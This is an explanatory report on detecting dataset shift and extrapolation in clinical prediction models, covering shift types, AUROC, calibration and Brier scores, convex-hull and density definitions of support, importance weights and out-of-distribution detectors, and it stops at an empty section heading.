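# Monitoring the inputs of clinical prediction models: age, vital signs, images, missing data and referral source as signs of extrapolation

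## Clinical prediction models and the data they receive after deployment

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that takes information about a patient and returns the probability of a health outcome. The outcome can be a condition the patient has now, in a diagnostic model, or something that happens later, in a prognostic model. Under the usual definition, given in *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-AI)*, a model uses at least two pieces of information per patient. These can be of almost any kind, such as medical history, a physical examination, a blood test, a scan or a treatment already given. They are called the model's inputs, predictors, features or covariates, and the outcome is also called the label. Well-known examples of these models include the Framingham score for cardiovascular disease and FRAX for fractures. *TRIPOD+AI statement*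 (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of newly published models at thousands a year.

The running example is a model that predicts whether a newly admitted patient will die in hospital. Its inputs are age, vital signs such as heart rate and blood pressure, laboratory tests, and route of admission, such as through the emergency department, from a nursing home or for planned surgery. *Index Blood Tests and National Early Warning Scores* describes a real model close to this one, a decision tree for emergency patients at one English hospital, where 5.69% of 23,248 admissions in a year ended in death. The tree uses age, four blood tests and a score that summarizes the vital signs to sort patients into 17 groups with death rates from 0.2% to 60%. The researchers excluded the patients who lacked some of these measurements, about 30% of emergency admissions.

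In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) built a model from the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Every 24 hours, it uses 91 inputs to predict whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks. Route of admission can also be an input to clinical prediction models. SAPS II, an intensive care severity score that *I-SPEC* (2020) draws on, distinguishes between scheduled surgical, unscheduled surgical and medical admissions.

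A team fits a clinical prediction model to data from past patients with known outcomes. After a hospital starts using it, the model receives data from new patients before anyone knows their outcomes.

### From the bedside to the model

The values a model receives can change even when the patient has not, because the data pass through several stages on the way and any of them can alter the values. For a heart rate, a bedside monitor takes the reading, and a nurse or an electronic interface files it in the hospital's record system, which stores it under a code with a timestamp. When a prediction is due, a program looks up the codes on its list, converts units, reduces many readings to one (the latest, or an hourly average), fills in missing values and passes the result to the model. A scan goes from the scanner through software that builds the image, then to an archive, then to another program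 that resizes and rescales it for the model.

Sometimes the instrument that measures a model's input changes. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Hospitals have adopted high-sensitivity troponin tests, so a "detectable" level no longer means what it used to. The paper also lists a hip-fracture model that turned out to rely on particular scanners and technicians.

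Codes change too, and a change can remove an input entirely. In 2008 the Boston hospital that supplies MIMIC, a public database of intensive-care records, replaced its record system. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) reports that heart rate moved from code 211 to code 220045. A program still looking for code 211 would find no heart rate for any new patient, even if the monitors were working.

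The timing of measurements affects predictions even when every value is correct. Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, kept about a quarter of each patient's measurements from 48-hour intensive-care records. For the same patients and number of measurements, predictions of death were better when the measurements kept were spread across the two days than when they were chosen at random.

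The procedure in *I-SPEC* fills in a missing value with the patient's last reading or, if there is no earlier reading, with the hospital's average. For a patient with no sodium result, the model therefore still receives a sodium value, which is an average from other patients.

### What can shift

Write X for the inputs and Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 for death and Y = 0 for survival. The joint distribution P(X, Y) describes how often each combination of inputs and outcome turns up, and it splits into two factors:

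P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X)

P(X) is how often patients of each description arrive. P(Y | X) is the risk of death for a patient of a given description, which the model estimates. A hospital can monitor P(X) hour by hour, but it learns about P(Y | X) only when outcomes come in.

Input drift is a change in P(X) over time, whether or not P(Y | X) also changes.

Under covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) stays the same. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) gives the example of a model fitted to elderly patients and then applied to younger ones, where the same diagnostic logic holds for both. In the running example, a nursing home might open nearby and send the hospital more 88-year-olds, but an 88-year-old with given readings would run the same risk as before.

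Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X). *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model fitted to COVID-19 patients before vaccination, which would dangerously overestimate deaths once most people had the vaccine. Patients' ages and oxygen levels could look the same as before. The pandemic also changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, and a Michigan hospital switched off its sepsis alerts. Some authors, including Guan and colleagues, use the term only when P(X) stays the same. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (Wan, Caffo and Vedula, 2022) drops that condition because several shifts can occur together in practice. This report uses the wider definition from here on because it suits hospitals better.

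The right name for a change in the data depends partly on what the model measures. If vaccination status is one of the inputs, the arrival of a vaccine is a change in P(X). But a model fitted before the vaccine existed has no basis for using that input, because its training data included no vaccinated patients.

Label shift is the reverse case, in which P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same. Influenza is the standard example. People with flu have much the same symptoms in July and January, but there are more of them in January. Suppose 5% of the patients tested in summer have flu, and a well-fitted model gives one of those tested a 20% chance of having it. If the rate rises to 10% in winter, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by (0.10/0.90) ÷ (0.05/0.95), or about 2.1, and the correct probability for a patient with identical symptoms becomes 35%. Label shift therefore changes both P(X)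 and P(Y | X). Fevers become more common, which input monitoring can detect, and the model's old probabilities are now too low. Adjusting the model's intercept corrects them if the hospital knows the new rate, though Wan and colleagues note that an accurate rate is hard to get in clinical use.

Inputs alone can't confirm that a change is pure covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but P(Y | X), the distribution of outcomes given those inputs, stays the same. Wan and colleagues describe research comparing sleep measurements in the general population with those of patients referred to sleep clinics. Matching people from the general population to the clinic patients on every measured characteristic did not give equivalent predictions, because nobody had measured all the reasons doctors refer patients. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment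 Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, point out that a test for covariate shift assumes P(Y | X) is constant, and that monitoring teams typically can't verify this without testing for it explicitly.

### Measuring whether predictions are worse

"Worse" needs a definition, because the three most common measures of a model's performance can give conflicting results. Suppose a model predicts risks of death of 40% and 10% for two patients who die, and 20%, 5% and 5% for three who survive.

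AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model ranks a random patient who dies above a random patient who survives. There are 2 × 3 = 6 such pairs here. The model ranks five of them correctly and one incorrectly (the death at 10% against the survivor at 20%), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted probabilities, dividing them all by 100 would leave it unchanged, as Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) note in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*.

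A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match observed frequencies. For example, one in five of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% should die. As a rough overall check, the five predictions add up to 0.8 expected deaths, and two patients died. The same ratio in a large sample would show that the model badly underestimates risk, but five patients are too few to judge.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting death as 1 and survival as 0. Lower scores are better. In this example the score is (0.6² + 0.9² + 0.2² + 0.05² + 0.05²) / 5 = 0.243. Giving every patient a 40% risk, the actual death rate, would score 0.240, which is slightly better even though the model has a respectable AUROC and a constant prediction can't rank patients at all. The score also depends on how common the outcome is. Giving everyone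 the true average risk scores 0.09 when 10% die and about 0.05 at the English hospital's 5.69%. A fall in the death rate can therefore improve the Brier score even if the model hasn't improved.

Real models can also rank patients well while giving inaccurate risks. Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX, which estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women. Its AUROC was 0.91, yet there were 23% more cancers than it predicted. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four deployed systems, one of which predicts transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. That model's AUROC fell only from 0.82 before deployment to 0.81 in the first six months, but its calibration slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88. The slope should be 1 and drops below 1 when predictions are too extreme. Later the AUROC fell to 0.78 and the slope to 0.71.

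The Boston code change lowered the AUROC of one of Nestor and colleagues' mortality models by 0.29, equivalent to a fall from 0.79 to 0.5, which is chance. When the researchers grouped the old and new codes under shared clinical concepts such as "heart rate", the loss was 0.06.

### Why anyone watches the inputs

If outcomes came quickly, cost nothing and were plentiful, a hospital could compute these measures every week and ignore input drift. It usually can't.

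Outcomes become known only after a delay, which across Kopanitsa's four systems typically ranged from 24–72 hours for a transfer to intensive care to 2–8 weeks for a confirmed diagnosis. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested an alarm set to go off when precision (the share of flagged patients who really have the condition) fell by more than 5%. When outcome labels arrived a month late, the alarm never went off during the simulation.

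Labels also cost money. Recording a death costs little, but a diagnosis may require a specialist to reread the scan. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, an audit of models meant to prompt end-of-life planning, obtained its labels by asking clinicians whether they would be surprised if the patient died within a set period. This is quick, but across 16 earlier studies the question identified anywhere from 12% to 93% of the patients who died within a year. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) discusses using language models to extract labels from radiology reports instead, and warns that these labels introduce errors of their own. The same review raises a more serious problem, which is that a model's advice can change the outcome used to judge it. For example, if a high score prompts a doctor to treat a patient urgently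 and the patient survives, the prediction counts as a false alarm.

Rare outcomes also make a fall in performance hard to detect. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses hospital data in which only 3.99% of the 72,316 patients in the earliest group died within 14 days. The English hospital had roughly 1,900 usable admissions and about 110 deaths a month. By the standard formula, an AUROC of 0.85 estimated from one such month has a margin of error of about ±0.05. A unit a tenth of that size would have about 11 deaths a month and a margin of about ±0.14. It would need to pool most of a year's patients to distinguish a fall from 0.85 to 0.80 from chance variation.

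Inputs have none of these problems, because the model needs them to make a prediction and they are therefore available for every patient at that moment. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) propose monitoring inputs continuously and obtaining labels when the inputs shift. However, Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

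Monitoring inputs tracks a model's performance only indirectly. In Kore and colleagues' chest X-rays, a test on the images and the model's outputs detected the arrival of COVID-19, although the average AUROC hardly changed. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, the model got worse, but the input monitors gave only scattered alerts, unrelated to the size of the drift.

### Where the model has no data

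If the share of patients over 85 doubles, a model trained on thousands of such patients already has evidence about them, but a model trained only on patients up to age 52 has to extrapolate. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* creates the second situation by training a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then adding patients aged 85 and over to the test data. A monitor that compares this month's ages with last year's could report the same change in both cases, and both models would still return probabilities in the same format.

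A model extrapolates when it predicts outside the support of its training data, the region of input space where past patients are dense enough to inform it. For any input that drifts, whether it is an age, a blood test, a scan or a missing value, the question is when the change means that the model is extrapolating.

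## What it means for a model to extrapolate

Researchers use the word extrapolation in at least three ways. A new patient can fall outside the training data's range for a single variable, outside the convex hull of the training data, or inside the hull but in a region with few training patients. Each definition covers some patients that the previous one does not.

### Ranges, hulls and gaps

Suppose a model's training patients were all aged 25 to 60. A hospital can detect that a 70-year-old is outside that range by checking a list of minimum and maximum values. Yousefzadeh and Cao (2022), in *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?*, describe a patient this check would miss. In their example, the training ages run from 25 to 60 overall, but only from 30 to 40 among Hispanic patients. A 50-year-old Hispanic patient would pass a check of one variable at a time, because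 the age is within the overall range and the training set includes Hispanic patients, even though none of them is older than 40.

A check against the convex hull flags this patient. The hull is the smallest convex region that contains every training point, and in two dimensions it has the shape of a rubber band stretched around pins. With age on the horizontal axis and ethnicity on the vertical axis (1 for Hispanic patients, 0 for everyone else), the hull is a four-sided figure with corners at ages 25 and 60 on the bottom edge and 30 and 40 on the top edge. The 50-year-old Hispanic patient is outside the hull, level with the top edge but 10 years to the right of it.

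Equivalently, a patient is outside the hull exactly when some weighted sum of the variables is higher for that patient than for every training patient. One such sum here is age plus 20 points for being Hispanic. No training patient scores above 60, and this patient scores 70.

Training data often have gaps, and the convex hull includes them. For example, a model might be fitted to patients aged 20 to 40 from a maternity unit and patients aged 75 to 95 from a geriatric ward. A 57-year-old would be within the overall age range and inside the hull, but the closest training patient would be 17 years younger. *Application of convex hull analysis for the evaluation of data heterogeneity* uses two separate clusters like these to argue that being inside the hull is necessary but not sufficient for reliable prediction.

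The support of the training data therefore has to be defined by density. In textbook statistics, the support of a distribution is the set of values that can occur at all, which includes age 57 for hospital patients. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) point out in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* that this definition is too broad in practice, because a flexible model predicts poorly wherever its sample has few or no points, even if a larger sample would have contained more.

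Density is a matter of degree. If the true risk of death at 57 is 12%, the death rate among 1,000 training patients of that age has a standard error of about 1 percentage point. Among 10 patients it is about 10 points, which makes the observed rate nearly useless on its own. A model can also use data from patients aged 50 or 65, but how well that works depends on how quickly risk changes with age, so no single number of patients marks the edge of the support. In *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022) warn that predictive models are typically unreliable where training observations are sparse. *Can Synthetic Data Improve Symbolic Regression Extrapolation Performance?* (2025) plots the errors of one non-clinical model, which grow as the local density of training data falls.

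### How far outside the hull is a patient?

Yousefzadeh and Cao measure the distance from a patient to the hull by finding the nearest point on it. Write x for the new patient and x₁, …, xₙ for the training patients, each a list of numbers. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of training patients, so the task is to choose the weights α₁, …, αₙ that

minimize ‖α₁x₁ + … + αₙxₙ − x‖², subject to αᵢ ≥ 0 for every i and α₁ + … + αₙ = 1.

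This is a convex constrained least-squares problem, so standard algorithms find the true minimum. A distance of zero means the patient is inside the hull. A hospital that only wants a yes or no can check whether any permitted weights reproduce x exactly, as *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) does.

For the 50-year-old Hispanic patient, the nearest point is a person aged 49.98 who is 50% Hispanic. Yousefzadeh and Cao can rule out such answers by requiring every category to take a value that a patient could actually have. That leaves a 50-year-old who is not Hispanic, at a distance of 1, and a 40-year-old who is, at a distance of 10. The first is nearer only because age is measured in years. In decades, both are at a distance of 1. Changing units never moves a patient into or out of the hull, but it changes the distance and can change which point is nearest.

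The same problem affects their main clinical result. They took 1,048,575 health records of US veterans with HIV, each with 23 variables, and set aside 20% as a test set. About 15% of the test records were outside the hull of the other 838,860, at an average distance of about 175. One record, at a distance of 189, was for a severely underweight 59-year-old man with an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) of 5. eGFR measures kidney function, and a value below 60 suggests kidney disease. The nearest point on the hull corresponded to a 54-year-old man with an eGFR of 88. The researchers say a doctor would treat these as entirely different cases.

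But the distance of 189 depends on the units used. Recomputing it from the paper's listed values shows that every variable was left in its raw unit. A gap of 123 in platelet count contributes 42% of the squared distance. Creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, contributes only 0.3%, even though the man's level was 10.9 and the hull point's was 1.1. Many European laboratories report creatinine in µmol/L. In those units the gap would be about 866 and would make up most of the squared distance. The search would then have picked a different nearest point, quite possibly one with failing kidneys. So the eGFR of 88 does not show that the training data lacked patients with kidney failure. Dividing each variable by its standard deviation before measuring distance would be a better start, though that scaling is also a choice.

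The 15% doesn't depend on the units, but it has other weaknesses. The researchers split the data by record, and one of the 23 variables is the number of days between visits, so the same veteran may well have records in both the training and test sets. That would make the test records more similar to the training records than new patients' records would be. The total number of records is exactly the number of rows that an Excel sheet can hold below its header, so the file may be missing some. Most importantly, the study did not test whether any model's predictions were worse for the 15%.

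Smaller datasets can leave more people outside the hull of the training data. In a US census dataset with 32,561 training records, the same researchers found that 52% of test records fell outside the hull. For 7% of test records, no training record had the same combination of gender, race, country of origin, marital status and class of work.

### Hull overlap between hospitals

*Application of convex hull analysis* did look at performance. It compared intensive-care patients from three German hospitals and from MIMIC, the Boston database, using 21 variables such as oxygen saturation and bicarbonate. The researchers drew a hull for each of the 210 pairs of variables, after removing outliers because a few stray readings can greatly enlarge a hull. Hospital B's coverage of hospital A is the share of A's patients who fall inside B's hull, averaged over the pairs. This measure is lenient because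 a patient can be inside every two-variable hull and still be outside the hull of all 21 variables.

MIMIC's hulls contained nearly all the German patients, but the German hulls left out more of the MIMIC patients. The researchers then trained a model in each hospital to recognize acute respiratory distress syndrome, a form of lung failure, on the first day of intensive care. The MIMIC model did about as well on the German patients as on its own. The German models' AUROCs all fell most on MIMIC, and the largest drop was 0.26, for a model that had scored 0.94 in its own hospital.

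Extrapolation explains only part of that loss. A model trained on MIMIC reached only 0.79 there, so 0.15 of the 0.26 arises because prediction is harder at that hospital. The datasets also used different diagnostic codes for the syndrome, and its official definition changed in 2012, partway through the period they cover. Still, the direction of the losses matches the direction of the coverage, which a symmetric comparison can't show. A classifier could tell any two hospitals apart almost perfectly, including pairs where a model moved from one to the other without any loss.

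### Nearly everyone is outside when there are many variables

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue against using the hull at all. They start from a theorem about points scattered uniformly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point is almost certain to fall inside the hull if there are more than 2^(d/2)/d training points, and outside it if there are fewer. Subasri and colleagues had 143,049 patients for their Toronto model, but with its 91 inputs the threshold is about 550 billion.

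The theorem describes a limit, and hospital patients don't fill a ball uniformly, so the figure is only a rough guide. For 23 variables it gives 126 patients, yet the veterans study still had 15% outside the hull with more than 800,000 records. But real data follow the same pattern. Balestriero and colleagues used a training set of a million photographs and a network that summarizes each photograph as 512 numbers. When they used 10 of these numbers, 90% of new photographs fell inside the hull. With 20 it was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%.

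With one variable, such as age, a patient can fall outside the training data's range only by being older or younger than every training patient. But 91 variables can be combined into infinitely many weighted sums, and nearly every new patient is outside the convex hull of the training data because at least one of these sums is higher or lower than for any training patient. This happens even without drift, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) notes, because in high dimensions most of the data lie near the boundary. Image models do well on test photographs that are almost all outside the hull, so being outside it doesn't by itself mean that a prediction is bad.

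Curved relationships between variables can put more patients outside the hull. In one simulation by Balestriero and colleagues, a single hidden quantity determined every variable, yet the number of points needed for the hull to contain a new one still grew exponentially with the number of variables. The veterans data include one such curved relationship, because laboratories calculate eGFR from creatinine, age and sex, and eGFR falls steeply at first and then levels off as creatinine rises. If three patients have the same age and sex, and one has a creatinine halfway between the other two, that patient is on the curve but not on the straight line between them. This alone may put some of the 15% outside the hull.

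Two replies limit the objection. Yousefzadeh and Cao accept that a point outside the hull may come from the same distribution as the training data, but they still want doctors to know about it. They recommend checking each patient instead of judging by the number of variables. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, argues that the raw number of dimensions is misleading. He found that the 128 numbers in the last hidden layer of some image classifiers could be compressed to 8, or even 4, while keeping the accuracy. In that smaller space, nearly all the test images were inside the hull.

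Bonnasse-Gahot's other result, which matters more for hospitals, comes from comparing test images inside and outside the hull. He kept 16 dimensions, which put about half the images inside. Distance to the nearest training image predicted errors well, but being inside the hull did not reliably predict them after he accounted for distance. An image just outside the hull was likely to be classified correctly if it was close to a training image, and an image inside the hull was more likely to be misclassified if it was far from all of them. He used handwritten digits and small photographs rather than patient data, but the result is consistent with the example of the 57-year-old in the gap.

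The hull is therefore of limited use. For a score with five or six inputs and thousands of training patients, it usefully identifies patients whose combination of values is more extreme than any in the training data. For a scan, or a record with 91 inputs, nearly every patient would fall outside it. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) discusses an enlarged hull as a compromise, but an enlarged hull still contains the regions without training data that were inside the original. Local density and distance don't have these particular defects, and most detectors for single unusual patients are based on them.

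### What models predict where they have no data

What a model predicts outside its support depends heavily on the type of model. Suppose the training patients were no older than 80. A logistic regression model fitted to them gives

log-odds of death = −6 + 0.05 × age.

The logistic model's log-odds are −2 at age 80, a risk of 12%, and −1.25 at 95, a risk of 22%. A decision tree fitted to the same patients, with a last branch that covers the oldest ones, predicts 12% at 80, 95 and 110. The two models agree wherever there are data to check them against, but at 95 the logistic model predicts nearly twice the risk that the tree does. The training data can't show which is right, because that requires the outcomes of patients aged about 95.

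Random forests have the same limitation. In the simulations in *Progression* (2024), an ordinary random forest predicted constant values outside the training data, while a version that fits straight lines locally continued in a straight line. Its predictions were much better, but they were still wrong when the true curve was quadratic or cubic.

Neural networks are harder to summarize. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that a common type, built from units called ReLUs, quickly becomes linear along any straight path out of the training data. In a classifier, this can push the predicted risk towards 0% or 100%, and *Exactness at Inference* (2026) cites earlier work showing that ReLU networks can be arbitrarily confident far from their data. It also tested a network with a smoother unit, the GELU, which goes flat on one side, but the network's output still did not level off in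 either direction. By contrast, *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) finds that predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs become stranger, roughly the best guess a network could make without any input. For a model of hospital deaths, that guess is the average death rate. If this happened at the English hospital, where 5.69% of admissions ended in death, a very unusual 95-year-old would get a reassuring risk of about 6% that reflected almost nothing about the patient. A hospital would have to test its own network to find out whether its predictions become extreme or drift towards the average.

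Some models indicate when they are short of data. A Gaussian process predicts from a patient's similarity to past patients. Far from the data, its prediction returns to a preset average and its estimated uncertainty grows. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) puts Gaussian processes in the leaves of a decision tree for this reason.

More data of the same kind doesn't help a model extrapolate much. In *TabularMath*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave nine methods tables of arithmetic problems and tested them on rows whose answers were mostly larger than any in training. The four tree-based methods can't output a number above the largest training answer, and got at most 0.2% of these rows right. Going from 128 training rows to 2,048 raised the accuracy of the best method, a neural network called TabPFN, by 22.5 points on ordinary test rows but by only 0.4 points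 on the rows with larger answers. These numbers won't carry over to a hospital, because arithmetic has exact answers, unlike clinical prediction, and because most of the inputs in this test were within their training ranges. But adding ten thousand 60-year-olds to a training set would probably do little to improve a model's predictions for 95-year-olds.

Engelke and colleagues stress that any guarantee outside the data has to come from an assumption. One method they review assumes that a curve is no steeper outside the data than inside. Suppose that, between ages 25 and 80, the log-odds never fell with age and never rose by more than 0.08 a year, reaching −2 at age 80. If the same limits hold up to age 95, the log-odds at 95 are between −2 and −0.8, and the risk is between 12% and 31%. This range is wide, but it shows the uncertainty that a single estimate of 12% or 22% would hide.

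### More of the same patients, or new ones

Importance weights separate a change in the proportions of patients whom the training data already cover from the arrival of patients whom they don't. Write p(x) for how common patients with inputs x were in training, and q(x) for how common they are now. The weight of a training patient is

w(x) = q(x) / p(x).

If the share of patients over 85 doubles, each training patient over 85 gets twice the weight in the model's average error. Under covariate shift, where the risk for given inputs x stays the same, this weighted average estimates the model's average error on the new patients without their outcomes.

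The price is precision, because a few heavily weighted patients end up doing most of the work. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, measure this with the effective sample size. As a fraction of the n training patients, it is

(Σw)² / (n · Σw²).

With 1,000 training patients divided only into those over 85 and the rest, it works out as follows.

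| Share over 85 in training | Share over 85 now | Weight of a training patient over 85 | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 2 | 950 |
| 1% | 50% | 50 | 40 |
| 0% | 10% | undefined | none |

In the top row, the share of very old patients doubles, which would set off many monitors, and the hospital loses the equivalent of 50 patients out of 1,000. In the middle row, the weights are still finite, but 10 old patients have to represent half the hospital's patients. In the bottom row, the weight would be 10% divided by zero, and reweighting can't produce evidence about patients who are absent from the data.

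Adding variables can lower the effective sample size but never raise it, as Maia Polo and Vicente prove for the underlying distributions. If 91 independent inputs each shifted as mildly as in the top row, the fraction left would be 0.95 to the power of 91, or about 1%. Real inputs overlap heavily, so the true loss would be smaller, but many small shifts can still add up to a large one. Weights can also be finite everywhere and still have no upper limit. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much of the existing theory assumes they are bounded or known exactly.

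In practice nobody knows p and q. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, get the weights from a classifier that uses a patient's inputs to estimate the odds of belonging to the new population. They show that a model with the correct form doesn't need refitting with weights, because it is already right for every covered patient. Its average performance can still change. In their simulation the errors grow with the input, so a population with higher inputs has a larger average error, even though the relation between input and outcome is the same. A hospital that admits more patients whose outcomes are hard to predict will see the same effect without any extrapolation.

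All of this requires positivity, which means that every kind of patient in the new population could also have appeared in the old one. The method in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) splits a fall in performance into parts, and it has the same limit. It can detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcome only for inputs that are common in both the old and the new data. Losses on cases that were rare or absent in training go into a separate term, and the paper proposes collecting such cases and retraining the model to reduce them.

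Until those cases arrive, the options are poor. *Transportability without positivity* (2023), which is about applying study results to new populations, reviews two common ones. A hospital could withhold predictions for patients over 85, but those are the patients it needed predictions for. It could drop age from the model, but that is safe only if age adds little once the other inputs are known, which is hard to believe for a model of hospital deaths. The paper proposes a third option, filling the gap in the data with a simulation model. Predictions for patients over 85 would then depend on the simulation's assumptions.

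## Recognising a patient unlike the training data

A hospital that wants to withhold or flag predictions for patients unlike the training data has to recognise each of these patients individually, without knowing their outcomes. Machine-learning researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. A detector gives each new patient a score, which should be higher the less the patient resembles the training data, and the hospital chooses a cut-off. Studies of detectors usually report an AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen unusual patient scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one.

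### Scores computed from the inputs

The simplest check sets a minimum and a maximum for every input. *Assessing Model Applicability*, a teaching text for clinical laboratories, shows a blood panel with a sodium of 83 and a glucose of 1,500 (normal values in US units are about 140 and 100). The other results are all very low, as they would be if fluid from a glucose drip had diluted the sample. Limits on sodium or glucose would stop this record before it reached the model. Because each limit applies to a single input, this check misses patients whose values are unusual only in combination.

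The Mahalanobis distance takes combinations into account. Write x for the patient's inputs, μ for the training averages and Σ for the covariance matrix, which describes how much each input varies and how the inputs vary together. The squared distance is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

Suppose systolic and diastolic blood pressure have a correlation of 0.8. A patient two standard deviations above average on both has a distance D of 2.1. A patient two standard deviations above average on systolic pressure and two below on diastolic has a D of 6.3, because high systolic pressure rarely occurs with low diastolic pressure. Changing the units of an input doesn't change D, which avoids the problem with the raw distances in the veterans study. The laboratory text sets the cut-off at the 99.9th percentile of the training distances, so one training patient in a thousand exceeds it.

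This distance treats the training data as a single cluster. In the earlier example of a maternity unit and a geriatric ward, the average age would be about 57 if the two groups were the same size, so the 57-year-old in the gap would get a distance of nearly zero. The distance to the nearest training patients would be large, because the closest one is 17 years younger. But this method requires the variables to be scaled sensibly and the training records to stay available. A related score, the local outlier factor, compares the density of data around the patient with the density around the patient's neighbours.

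Density models estimate how common each combination of inputs was in training and flag patients where the estimate is low. A kernel density estimator places a small bump on every training patient and adds up the bumps. Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, warn that the performance of kernel density estimators degrades exponentially as the number of inputs grows. A normalizing flow is a neural network that converts the training data into a normal distribution by reversible steps, which makes the density easy to compute.

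An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. The one in *Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) compresses 588 numbers per patient to 15. A patient's unfamiliarity is scored by the reconstruction error, usually the sum of squared differences between the original and rebuilt values. Fifteen numbers are enough to rebuild the 588 only if the inputs follow the patterns of the training data, so the error tends to be large for a patient whose inputs don't.

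Zadorozhny and colleagues compared six such detectors at an Amsterdam intensive care unit, for use alongside a model that predicts readmission or death after discharge. They trained the detectors on data from patients' last day in the unit, then tested them on patients the prediction model was not meant for. The flow model recognised COVID-19 patients with an AUROC above 0.90, while an autoencoder and two other detectors exceeded 0.70. For patients on drugs that support the heart or blood pressure, the flow model's AUROC was 0.97 to 0.98.

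When the outcome is rare, a density-based detector may flag the patients the model is supposed to find. Patients who die, for example, may be so few and so ill that they lie in sparse regions of the data. Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti (2020) saw signs of this in *Uncertainty Estimation for Classification and Risk Prediction on Medical Tabular Data*. When they removed the patients with the highest reconstruction errors, their mortality model's AUROC fell slightly, probably because some extremely sick patients are unusual but easy to classify.

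### The model's own uncertainty

A hospital could also do without a separate detector and use the prediction itself. For a predicted risk p, the entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

which is 1 at a risk of 50% and 0 at 0% or 100%. But a risk of 50% can be very well founded, for instance if half of a thousand similar patients died. Entropy alone can't separate that case from a shortage of data.

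Researchers can try to recognise a patient unlike the training data by training several models on the same task, called an ensemble, and checking whether their predictions disagree. If two networks both predict a probability of 50%, their average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does each network's own prediction. If one predicts 5% and the other 95%, the average still has an entropy of 1 bit, but each network's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.29 bits. The difference of 0.71 bits, called the mutual information, measures the disagreement.

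For regression models there is a more readable version. *Effective sample size* (2023) defines a number of patients "behind" one prediction: how many people with exactly these inputs would be needed for their average outcome to be as precise as the prediction. In linear regression the variance of a prediction is σ² xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x, where X is the table of training inputs and σ² the variance of the outcomes around the model. The average outcome of m identical patients has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

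m = 1 / [xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x].

The paper's example is a set of 1,214 heart-attack patients, of whom 28 were in shock when they arrived. In a linear model with age and shock as inputs, the effective sample size for the patients in shock was between 25.2 and 28.0. A doctor who tells such a patient that the prediction comes from a study of 1,214 people leaves out that the effective sample size for that patient is at most 28. Large studies have the same problem, though for fewer patients. A model with 15 predictors, fitted to 23,034 American patients, had an effective sample size below 30 for sixteen of those patients.

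The effective sample size m can be misleadingly high for patients with extreme inputs, for whom a hospital needs it most. For logistic regression the formula is m = 1 / [p(1 − p) · v], where p is the predicted risk and v is the variance of the predicted log-odds. A risk of 20% with a standard error of 0.25 on the log-odds gives m = 100. If a patient's inputs are so extreme that the log-odds are 10 and the standard error is 2, eight times larger, p(1 − p) is so small that m is about 5,500. This problem is acknowledged in the paper, where some younger heart-attack patients with a predicted risk close to zero had effective sample sizes above 1,214. The calculation also assumes that the model's formula is correct, which extrapolation puts in doubt.

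### Corrupted values and withheld patients

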